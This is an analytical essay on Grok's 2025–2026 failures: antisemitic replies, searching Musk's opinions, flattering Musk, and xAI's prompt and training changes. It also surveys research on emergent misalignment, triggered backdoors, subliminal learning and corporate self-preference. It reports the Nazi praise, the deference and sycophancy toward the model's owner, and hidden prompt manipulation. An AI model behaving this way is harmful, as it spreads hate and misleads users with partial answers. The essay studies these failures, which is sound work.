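Still, xAI's explanation doesn't account for the Hollywood reply, which dates from 5 July, before either set of lines was in place. Something else was already producing antisemitic answers. Wyatt Walls, the X user who had shared the February instruction, pointed to a much larger edit that had removed instructions to be careful with X posts and search results. That could have made Grok more likely to accept what it read. That explanation would also fit the revised prompt, which told Grok to assume that X users, too, were biased.

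The word "deprecated" implies that the code was once in use. If @grok had run with these instructions in the past without praising Hitler for hours, the instructions can't have been enough by themselves to cause the posts, and something about the model or the rest of the prompt must have changed since. xAI hasn't said when the old lines were last active.

Several specialists suspected that the model itself had changed. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause than the deleted line. If one line of a prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that was "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". thezvi was sure that the published line would not have made ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave this way, and considered extra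 training the default explanation. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought xAI had quietly deployed Grok 4 early. In Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she predicted that a fix would probably require retraining.

xAI says the fault was independent of the language model, and the behaviour of the private version supports this if both versions ran on the same model. The bot was also back within four days. That is too short for a new model, though possibly long enough for a quick round of post-training. Ringer's theory looks the weaker for it.

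The broader point about training survives, however. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that other companies' models can't be pushed into Nazism by adjusting a prompt. Even if the prompt did set Grok off, Bicking thought, the fact that it could do so showed a looser approach to safety. Post-training is where a company would normally make a model resist such pressure. On this view the restored lines triggered the posts, and weak training made them possible. (Some researchers suspected that narrow training on right-wing answers had spread into general malice, a mechanism that needs evidence of its own.)

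Musk's explanation, that users had manipulated Grok, is partly true. Neo-Nazi accounts plainly set out to provoke it. Users could also hide instructions in a post where readers wouldn't see them, so a screenshot may leave out whatever produced the reply. Grok is usually compared to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users baited into praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016. Tay's case suggests that a bot can go badly wrong on that site without any political instructions. Snoswell thinks the comparison fails because Grok's behaviour came at least partly from its design. Some of the replies also seem to have gone well beyond what anyone asked for. And if Grok was "too eager to please", one reason, by xAI's own account, is that the prompt told it to match the people it was talking to.

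The restored lines probably set off the posts of 8 July because xAI's training was too loose to keep Grok from following those lines. The published line may or may not have contributed.

### What outsiders can't rerun

A simple experiment could settle how much each set of lines contributed. Researchers would run each thread in which Grok praised Hitler, say, 50 times under each of four conditions: both sets of lines, only the published lines, only the restored lines, and neither. They would then count the extremist replies. If the restored lines alone produced nearly as many as both sets together, the published lines would not be to blame. If the replies appeared only when both sets were present, the combination would be responsible.

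xAI may have done something like this. It said that it had simulated the threads that triggered the replies, though it presented this as a check that the repair had worked. For the ablations it gave no numbers. It didn't say how many threads it had used, how often Grok produced extremist replies before and after xAI removed a line, or whether the published line was in the prompt throughout. Since both sets were active on 8 July, that last omission matters a lot. Removing the restored lines one at a time, with the published line always present, can't show what the published line was doing.

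Outsiders can reproduce only part of the setup. xAI printed the restored list in its apology, so anyone could have given it to Grok through the API along with a hostile thread. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper reran the published prompts this way to measure shifts in Grok's political answers. But the API doesn't include the software that gathered the posts for @grok, the searches it made that Tuesday, or any filter on its replies, and outsiders can't be certain which version of the model was running. If such a test produced no Nazi rhetoric, xAI could reply that the setup was different, and if it did produce some, that would show only that the lines can have this effect.

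The ablation findings are therefore xAI's own claims about its product, and xAI had reasons to prefer this account. It let xAI avoid blaming the language model in the same week that it launched Grok 4, or the political instruction, which it wanted to keep. But xAI gave exact times and wording, and the account required it to admit that it had once written a line, never seen by the public, about offending the politically correct. If xAI had been inventing an excuse, it could have chosen a less embarrassing one. It is reasonable to believe that the restored lines mattered a great deal, but whether they were the whole cause remains uncertain.

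Any conclusion about xAI's control over Grok must rest on what is true in both accounts. Whether the published line or the restored ones caused most of the damage, people at xAI had written an instruction against political correctness, and the company then switched off, deleted and apologised for the result.

### Musk's aim and Grok's posts

This is a better case than the February line or the South Africa edit because Musk made his aim public beforehand. In June he complained about a particular answer and asked for politically incorrect facts, and he later announced the improvement himself, but he did not ask for praise of Hitler. Hansen and others thought the published lines echoed his politics, although Quiroz-Gutierrez thought it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

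A mistake is a simpler explanation for the posts than a plan. xAI took the bot down on the first day, which was the day before a major launch, when a scandal was especially unwelcome. That is hard to reconcile with a plan, unless the planners were surprised by the outcry. One could still argue that Musk got what he wanted. James Medlock called the episode a case of "succeeding at alignment, given Elon’s posts", and The Verge pointed out that Musk had responded favourably to antisemitic claims on X. Techdirt argued in earnest that Musk only needed to make such theories seem normal by having a supposedly authoritative AI voice them.

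The published lines can be dated to the minute, but the restored lines are known only from xAI's account. Grok's ordinary political answers moved to the right that week, in line with Musk's complaint. The posts of 8 July went so far beyond his complaint that they count against the claim that he got roughly the behaviour he chose. Weak training, hostile users and the wish for engaging replies probably also contributed.

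Google had a similar problem with Gemini's pictures, where the company picked a direction and the model went absurdly far. One difference is that xAI's leaders apparently didn't know which instructions their chatbot was following. xAI said it normally tests @grok's prompt against a range of X users before a release. If so, the update of 7 July either wasn't tested or passed the tests, and the members of Congress asked which. This was the third time in five months that Grok had received instructions xAI said it had never meant to give.

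The pseudonymous commentator Roon, quoted by thezvi, thought this was the expected result of trying to change a model's politics through its prompt. Roon's view was that a company can do it, but the model becomes "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions" because the prompt conflicts with what it learned in training. Roon's alternative was to carefully write thousands of examples of good answers to touchy questions, which takes much longer.

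xAI stuck with the prompt for the time being. Its revision after the apology allowed Grok to ignore users who tried to force a partisan answer out of it, and asked for better evidence. The instruction to make politically incorrect claims stayed, after the worst week of publicity Grok had ever had. xAI disowned the posts and kept the aim.

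## Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions and its praise of him

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, a day after it had switched off @grok's text replies. Users soon noticed that when they asked the new model for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. In November @grok started ranking Musk above the world's best athletes and thinkers. Someone had written the lines behind the February, May and July failures, but no instruction to defer to Musk has ever come to light. If nobody ordered the deference, an owner's views can reach a model's answers without the owner deciding anything.

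### What Grok 4 looked up

Developers couldn't see Grok 4's reasoning, but the app showed users an outline of it, including the searches. The data scientist Jeremy Howard posted a video of himself asking Grok, "Who do you support in the Israel vs. Palestine conflict? One word answer only." The caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared, and Grok answered "Israel". Gizmodo reported that Grok had referred to 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk, so most of the web pages must have been about him too.

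Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the question himself and reproducing the result on his first attempt. Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions, searched the web for Musk's stance, and then searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)", which returns only posts from Musk's account. It wrote that it was checking whether his views would "guide the answer", and it again answered "Israel". But when another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

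CNBC's *Grok 4 appears to seek Elon Musk’s views when answering controversial questions* (2025) confirmed the Israel result. Reporters also tried other subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) summarises TechCrunch's tests, which covered immigration among other topics, and AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) adds Mars and the New York mayoral election.

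| Question | What Grok 4 did |
|---|---|
| "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." | Usually searched for Musk's views; in one reported case, searched for Grok's |
| The same, with "Who should one support" | Ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a comparison table |
| Questions about abortion, US immigration and the First Amendment | Searched for Musk's views |
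| "Should we colonize Mars?" | Read Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as the main answer |
| "Who do you support for the New York mayoral election?" | Read polls, then Musk's posts |
| "What's the best type of mango?" | Did not look up Musk |

Nobody in this group ran each question dozens of times, so the best evidence of how often Grok cited Musk is AFP's remark that it didn't in most cases.

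The answer about the mayoral election is the strongest evidence that Grok was doing more than gathering well-known people's opinions. Grok wrote that Musk's recent posts didn't mention the election, so the search had failed. It still assessed the candidates against his views, and wrote that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

### Why Grok looked him up

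Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, the obvious place to look for a cause, and saved a copy under his username, simonw (2025). The prompt doesn't mention Musk. For controversial questions, it calls for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders", which is close to the opposite of what Grok did. The copy lacked the specifications for Grok's tools, as a commenter pointed out, but Willison had asked separately for the search tool's instructions, and those didn't mention Musk either. One line in the prompt may have contributed indirectly by telling Grok not to "shy away from deeper and wider searches" of what "specific users/entities" had posted on X. That instruction makes it more natural to search one person's posts, but it doesn't specify whose.

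Willison's best guess was that Grok had inferred the link to Musk on its own. The prompt opens with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", and the model has learned in training that Musk owns xAI. When someone asks "who do you support", it has no opinion of its own to report, so it searches for a substitute, such as an earlier statement by Grok or the view of xAI's owner. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line from one of the outlines that states this link almost explicitly: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

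The "should one" version of the question supports this guess. It has the same subject, prompt and search tool, and differs only in not asking for Grok's own view. Grok responded by surveying both sides, though this was a single run. Grok also searched for Musk when answering the Mars question, which didn't ask what "you" think, but Musk is the best-known advocate of colonising Mars, and a human researcher might well have looked him up too.

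Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes the searches as deliberate manipulation, an "artificial ideology with a very human puppet master". It cites the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who ran into the same searches and noticed Grok trying to hide them. But in most of the reported cases the app displayed the search, which would be strange if the manipulation were meant to be secret. Searching would also be a clumsy method, since a company that wanted Grok to hold Musk's opinions could train it to hold them.

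It is harder to rule out that post-training rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, and that the model learned to search for his views as a result. A system prompt with no instruction to consult his views is not evidence against this. Outsiders had little evidence besides the prompt, because xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and safety tests. Nolan (2025) noted the omission a week later in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI published a card in August.

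### The change of 15 July

xAI responded in two steps. By 13 July it had put a note in the prompt which said that taking preferences from the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder. On 15 July it gave an explanation much like Willison's. Asked "What do you think?", xAI said, the model "reasons that as an AI it doesn't have an opinion", but it knows that xAI made it, and so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order "to align itself with the company".

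Willison (2025) reproduces the line that xAI added that day. Grok's responses had to come from "your independent analysis", not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk ...". Grok was to "provide your own reasoned perspective" if users asked about such preferences. If xAI's explanation is right, this last instruction is probably the more useful one, because Grok had been searching for lack of an opinion to give, and the instruction required it to form one.

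At least part of the text of the fix lasted. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a September paper on detecting ideological bias in language models, reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that still had the companion instruction from July to distrust outside sources on Grok's identity. The rule against relying on Musk's beliefs was in the published prompts in November, but it was listed as a recent addition, so xAI may have dropped it from some version in between or extended it to a new one. It is less certain whether the searches stopped. xAI gave no count of them before and after the change, and it is unclear whether the company ever made the promised fix to the model itself.

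### The praise of November 2025

Around 20 November, users of X found that @grok would rank Musk first at almost anything. In replies collected in The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*, it rated him fitter than LeBron James, funnier than Jerry Seinfeld and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. It also predicted that he would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match by "deploying gadgets". The Independent quotes the comparison with James, in which Grok wrote that Musk "edges out in holistic fitness" because he works 80 to 100 hours a week. At least some of the posts were deleted within hours.

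Musk said Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to make a model produce something it otherwise wouldn't. Some users were certainly doing this. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025) cites a Rolling Stone report that users were baiting the bot with increasingly absurd prompts. Grok said, for instance, that Musk would be the world's best drinker of urine, in answer to a question nobody would ask sincerely.

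Grok also praised Musk in response to plain questions, so baiting doesn't explain the pattern. When the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked it to identify "the single greatest person in history", it named Musk, as MobileSyrup (2025) reports. That request doesn't mention Musk or hint at an answer. The Daily Beast also noted that many of the prompts were open-ended. People bait a bot like this once they have seen how it behaves, which may explain why the funniest examples were so extreme.

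A small test by The Verge is more direct evidence against Musk's explanation. Its reporter asked the private version of Grok to compare Musk with James, and it replied that James "has a significantly better physique than Elon Musk". If the wording of such questions were the whole cause, both versions should have given the flattering answer. So something specific to @grok was probably responsible, such as its prompt, the posts it read, or the model behind it. The Verge found nothing in the published prompt that clearly explained the praise. The July rule didn't prohibit the praise, because it stops Grok from relying on Musk's opinions but doesn't cover Grok's opinion of Musk.

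xAI had released Grok 4.1 only days earlier, on 17 November, and by the company's own measurements it was easier to sway. In the test that xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 went along with the user at a rate of 0.07. Grok 4.1 did so at a rate of 0.19 when it reasoned first and 0.23 when it didn't. A more compliant model would fit Musk's story if users had been telling Grok how wonderful he was. It fits Suzdaltsev's question badly, and the card describes the version in the web and mobile apps, where The Verge got the sober answer.

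Asking @grok the same questions with another billionaire's name in place of Musk's would have been a simple and useful control. If Grok had also rated Jeff Bezos fitter than LeBron James, the fault would have been a tendency to favor whichever person the question seemed to promote, and Musk would have been its victim, as he said.

### Loyalty, training or retrieval

Search results can't have caused Grok's July searches for Musk's opinions, because Grok wrote his name into the query before any results came back. Results did cause Grok to give its surname as "Hitler" that week. Retrieval is a more plausible explanation for the November praise, since @grok works among posts on X, where Musk has many admirers, and the private version was unaffected. However, nobody outside xAI has shown which posts @grok was reading.

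A model's knowledge of who made it can't be enough to make it defer to that person. Morris (2025) reported in *Is Elon Musk a good person?* that Grok told users in January 2025 that Musk was not a good person. In February, Grok 3 called him the worst spreader of misinformation on X. Those versions presumably had the same information about their maker as Grok 4 did.

Still, telling a model which model it is can have a large effect. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match the names of AI systems with positive and negative words. Through the API, where GPT-4o apparently had no clear indication of its identity, it favoured its own name over its rivals' about 51% to 53% of the time, which is roughly chance. With one added line identifying it as ChatGPT, it favoured its own name 94% of the time against Gemini and 91% against Claude.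 When the line identified it as Gemini, GPT-4o favoured Gemini almost every time. Models also favoured their own companies and chief executives. The main experiments used GPT, Gemini and Claude, and matching words is very different from choosing whom to search for. But the result makes Willison's guess more plausible, because a single line about a model's identity can evidently lead it to favour its maker, even without an instruction to favour anyone.

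Researchers could test whether Grok 4 defers to Musk in particular or to the head of whichever company it believes built it. They would tell it that OpenAI had built it, then ask whom it supports in the Israel-Palestine conflict. If it searched for the opinions of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, its deference would depend on which company it believed had built it. If it still searched for Musk's, training had probably given his opinions a special status.

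More recent evidence suggests that Grok's partiality extended beyond two unusual weeks. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of question. Other models scored how favourable the answers were. The paper then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were about their own maker, after adjusting for how favourable each model's answers were in general and how damning each story was. On a scale from 0 for no partiality to 1 for the most extreme partiality possible, xAI's models scored 0.148, compared with 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no clear effect.

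One of the stories was a blog post about Grok 4's searches for Musk's views. When asked how a user should act towards xAI in light of it, Grok 4.3 answered "No changes needed" and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk". Finke and Casper picked this example because it was unusually favourable.

The questions included the articles themselves, so retrieval is an unlikely cause. A bare label can't fully explain the bias either, because three companies' models showed no partiality. Something in how companies build their models must matter, though Finke and Casper don't claim to know what. A company may have intended the bias or produced it by accident, for instance by training on its own employees' writing, or the model may have developed it as a goal of its own. Grok's results are harder to interpret because the stories about xAI were the most controversial in the pool Finke and Casper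 drew from. If many of those stories concerned Musk's politics, a model that shared his political leanings would defend him without any loyalty to xAI.

Grok does not always defer to Musk. In November 2026 it publicly criticised him for associating with a Nazi on X, according to *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026).

### Deference as a rival explanation

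Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein* attributes the November praise to Musk's repeated "fixes", each of which made Grok more flattering. That could be true even if nobody at xAI wanted the flattery. A team that keeps correcting a model's answers because its owner dislikes them may end up training it to give whatever answers he would like. Musk would then be responsible for the bias because he directed the tuning, even though he hadn't chosen that result.

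If Grok searched for Musk's posts only because of an inference from its maker's name, the searches would not be evidence of design control. Musk's ownership would still matter, since a Grok with a different owner would presumably have searched for that person's posts, but his decisions would not. Market selection doesn't explain the behaviour well either, because few customers are likely to have wanted a "truth-seeking" chatbot that checks its owner's opinions, and Grok's answer about a boxing match with Tyson exposed the product to ridicule.

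This makes some other evidence about Grok harder to interpret. When its answers agree with Musk's views, part of the agreement may come from deference that no one designed rather than from his control. The July fix is better evidence of control, at least over the instructions, because xAI said it disliked a behaviour and changed the prompt within a week of the launch.

xAI could measure the remaining bias if it wanted to. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a sycophancy score of 0.01%, but that is for giving in to a user's wrong answer. It also reports a bias rate of 20.4% on contentious issues, without a separate test for favouring Musk or the company. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* the section on behaviour covers only honesty under pressure and sycophancy.

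## Attempts to change Grok through training

Musk has usually blamed Grok's politics on its training. xAI has trained many new versions of Grok since he began complaining and has disclosed a little about how it trained them. There is no public evidence that it carried out his most ambitious idea, rewriting the text that Grok learns from.

### Two diagnoses

Musk has blamed two different stages of training for chatbot answers he disliked. In April 2023, before Grok existed, he told Fox News that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie", meaning that its human feedback taught the chatbot "not to say what the data actually demands that it say", as The Independent reports. Grok, which Musk's own company had post-trained, later gave answers he disliked too. In a reply to Jordan Peterson, he blamed the internet text it had learned from. Peterson thought academic texts were just as bad, according to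 TechCentral.

Hiring different raters would be cheap, but it would fix the problem only if the raters caused it. If the problem comes from internet text, xAI needs different training text, which is very expensive.

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, has measured the politics of chatbots since ChatGPT's release. For *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), he gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Five base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained for conversation, scored near the centre. Their scores would support Musk's earlier diagnosis, but the base models often answered incoherently, and Rozado called this part of his results inconclusive.

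Another possibility is that training a model to be accurate moves it to the left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models then tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. People had to decide what counted as true in the training sets, so the result doesn't prove that left-leaning views are correct more often. But it suggests that the goals of being "truth-seeking" and "non-woke" may conflict. It would also fit a complaint X users made about Grok 3, that Grok became more "woke" as it became more capable.

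### The plan to rewrite human knowledge

Musk announced a plan to retrain Grok after it gave an answer about political violence in June 2025. Grok had cited government sources such as the Department of Homeland Security, as Gold reported in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*, but Musk called the answer "objectively false". On 21 June, he posted that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which he thought of renaming Grok 4, to rewrite the corpus by "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then "retrain on that". He wrote that any model trained on "uncorrected data" contained "far too much garbage". VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* includes the full post.

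The rewriting itself would not be prohibitively expensive. Grok 4.5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires. SpaceX charges $2 per million tokens that Grok 4.7 reads and $6 per million that it writes, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). At those prices, reading 10 trillion tokens and writing as many would cost about $80 million, and the company's own costs are presumably lower.

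Deciding what counts as an error is hard. Grok can't check most historical or political claims against the world. It can only compare them with other texts and with what it has already learned, and Musk distrusts both. If xAI left the decisions to Grok, the rewritten corpus would mostly preserve the views Grok already expresses. If xAI told Grok how to treat contested subjects, the corpus would contain the views of whoever wrote those instructions, and outsiders couldn't find them among trillions of words. Rewriting the corpus under such instructions would give xAI's leaders much more influence over Grok than any prompt could.

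Musk's call for "divisive facts" had a similar problem. Czopek found replies claiming that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Someone would have had to separate the true suggestions from the false ones before training on them. xAI hasn't said whether anyone did this.

### What xAI has carried out

Grok 4 can't have been the product of Musk's plan. xAI released it 18 days after his post, far too soon to rewrite a corpus and pretrain a model on it, and the plan was to use Grok 4 for the rewriting. But xAI did shift the balance of its training toward reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching certain goals. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing power on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That figure doesn't show whether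 any of the goals were political.

xAI's model cards describe each model's training in a paragraph or two and sometimes give a figure for political bias.

| Model | What the company disclosed about training | Its own bias figure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Data from the internet, third parties, users, contractors and xAI itself | 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | The same mix | 0.79 with reasoning, 0.89 without |
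| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | An added middle stage to improve specific knowledge and skills | None |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | An AI judge that lowers the reward for unwanted behaviour | None |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | Mostly internet data, with some text written by Grok | 20.4%, on a different test |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Further training of Grok 4.5, partly on technical material that models generated | None |

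SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the August update of the EU disclosure, gives the fullest account. More than a year after Musk's post, the main source of training data was still publicly available material from the internet. SpaceXAI also used synthetic data, which is training text written by AI models, including Grok 4.3. It said it used this data to fill gaps in subjects, languages and formats where specialised data was scarce. Its employees and tutors wrote further material where nothing suitable existed, so both kinds of data supplemented the internet material rather than correcting it.

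SpaceXAI didn't say what share of the data was synthetic, and "internally generated" could cover many kinds of data, so the company may have rewritten part of the corpus without reporting it. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* lists the company's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". Grokipedia, the encyclopedia xAI built with Grok, is the closest thing to a rewritten corpus that the public can read.

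Some of the synthetic data could still affect Grok's politics indirectly. SpaceXAI built Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5 and, according to the model card, used Grok 4.5 to write example solutions in science, software and office work. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on traits through text unrelated to those traits. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the same model, trained on those lists, named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. This worked only when both models came from the same base, as Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 do. Any political lean in Grok 4.5 could therefore have carried over to Grok 4.6 without anyone choosing it.

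Even so, these newer models had little to do with @grok at first, because neither Grok 4.5 nor Grok 4.6 was in the consumer apps or on X at release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company pitched Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and office work than as a consumer chatbot, although Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking". In September SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 with a new base model, which would have been the natural time to use a corrected corpus, but Deutscher reports improvements in coding, law, chip design and safeguards.

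In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX employees at a company meeting that Grok would also learn from internal SpaceX data and inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*, 2026). "In a way, it will be trained on you," he said, and he suggested they think of themselves as its parents. He clearly intends to shape the model's values by choosing the people it imitates. But the company hasn't specified which data it will use, and there is no sign yet that it has trained a model this way.

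### From a guideline to an answer

xAI's staff can influence Grok's opinions most easily during post-training. Suppose xAI told its tutors to mark down any answer that settles a political dispute by citing a newspaper. The tutors would first write sample answers that followed this rule, and Grok would learn to imitate them. The tutors would then compare pairs of drafts, for example on whether the left or the right commits more political violence, and pick the better one.

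Those choices train a reward model. In the standard method, it gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the tutors' choices. The predicted probability that a tutor prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, the reward model predicts that tutors will prefer A about 73% of the time. With a three-point lead, the figure is about 95%. Grok then writes several answers to each of many thousands of questions, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning changes Grok's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to make high-scoring answers more likely. By the end, Grok follows the guideline even though it was never shown the text.

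The reward model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers, which may not be the rule. If the answers the tutors preferred happened to cite fewer sources of any kind, Grok might learn to leave out sources altogether.

An AI can also do the tutors' rating. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company has a language model judge how severe an unwanted behaviour is and lowers the reward accordingly. It applies the penalty either in situations designed to provoke the behaviour or across several kinds of training task at once. To change a rule, the company could edit the judge's instructions instead of retraining hundreds of people, so fewer employees would know about the rule and be able to leak it. xAI lists deception, sabotage, sycophancy and overconfidence as examples of unwanted behaviour but doesn't mention political slant.

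xAI laid off at least 500 generalist tutors in September 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). At the same time, the company planned to make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger. This suggests xAI wanted expert knowledge more than general ratings, though specialists can also follow political guidelines.

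xAI has not published its tutors' guidelines. It has described the machinery of post-training in outline, but the public record is thin on which political rules, if any, went into it. The fact that xAI could train Grok to be more conservative in this way is weak evidence that it did.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) suggests that the company relied heavily on the prompt, at least that year. It describes a test for "soft bias" that uses mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and vice versa. A very similar question set off Musk's complaint in June. An AI judge compares the tone of the two answers and gives 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some and 1 for significant bias. Grok 4 averaged 0.36 with xAI's prompt in place. xAI called instructions in the prompt its "primary safeguard" and said they sharply reduced political bias, but it didn't publish the score without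 them.

A month later Grok 4 Fast did much worse. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports an average of 0.79, so the judge must have found significant bias in at least 58% of the pairs. The test doesn't show which side the answers favoured, and the prompts and questions may have differed between the two models. But if xAI had already trained even-handedness into Grok, a new model with a similar mix of training data should not have scored so badly.

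### How little data it takes

Changing a model's politics by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, is cheap. In early 2023 Rozado spent less than $300 on computing to fine-tune a version of GPT-3 on about 5,000 examples of conservative answers. He called the result RightWingGPT. It scored as right-leaning on political orientation tests, where ChatGPT had scored as left-leaning.

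Rozado did this again with GPT-3.5 in his 2024 paper. He trained one model on synthetic text and excerpts from conservative magazines and authors, and another on left-wing equivalents. He used around 7 million tokens for each, less than a millionth of Grok 4.5's training text, and both models took on the political leaning he intended.

Chen and colleagues (2024) found that such changes also spread from one subject to another. For *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, they collected about 6,000 instructions on six political topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning response, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model on single topics. A model trained on right-wing answers about one topic tended to move right on the others, even unrelated ones.

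One likely reason is that models already represent political perspective internally. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked models to write in the style of various American politicians. They could use the models' internal activity to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was, and could make the models' text more liberal or conservative by adjusting that activity. Fine-tuning may therefore only need to strengthen representations that the model learned in pretraining.

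A right-wing chatbot can be made for $300, yet Musk was still complaining about Grok in the summer of 2025. Rozado's models only had to give conservative answers, while Grok also has to be right about medicine and baseball, stay consistent through long conversations, and deal with search results that contradict it. Musk also wanted answers that were both politically incorrect and true, and he wanted Grok to reject a claim about political violence that it could back with government statistics. Changing a model's answers about the proper size of the state is much easier than making it reject one set of figures while still relying on similar figures elsewhere.

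### When narrow training spreads

The effects of fine-tuning can also spread in much worse ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. None of the examples were about politics or morality. The researchers asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time. It praised Nazis, recommended violence and argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

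In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and training on the same code produced almost no malicious answers. The harm therefore came from the examples' implication that the assistant would secretly damage the person it was helping. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave malicious answers about 50% of the time when the phrase was present, but otherwise seemed normal, giving them less than 0.1% of the time.

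Later studies found the same effect with other kinds of data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona", and found that training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and others trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography but were individually harmless, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model took on Hitler's persona and became malicious in general.

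These results resemble @grok's posts of 8 July 2025, and some researchers suspected the same cause. If xAI had trained Grok on offensive answers to make it less politically correct, Grok might have learned to imitate the sort of person who enjoys giving them. The "divisive facts" would have been particularly risky training data, because a claim that vaccines killed millions is bad medical advice, similar to the data that Turner, Soligo and colleagues used.

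There are good reasons to doubt that this happened. Nobody outside xAI has shown that the company trained Grok on such data before July, and xAI says its ablations traced the posts to lines in the prompt. Conservative opinions also differ from sabotaged code, because a model can learn to argue sincerely for lower immigration without learning that it is malicious. The private version of Grok behaved normally, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The trigger experiment shows that a badly trained model can seem fine until something in the context triggers bad behavior, and a hostile thread on X might do that. The bot's return within four days doesn't rule out a training problem either, because the OpenAI researchers needed so few examples to repair a model.

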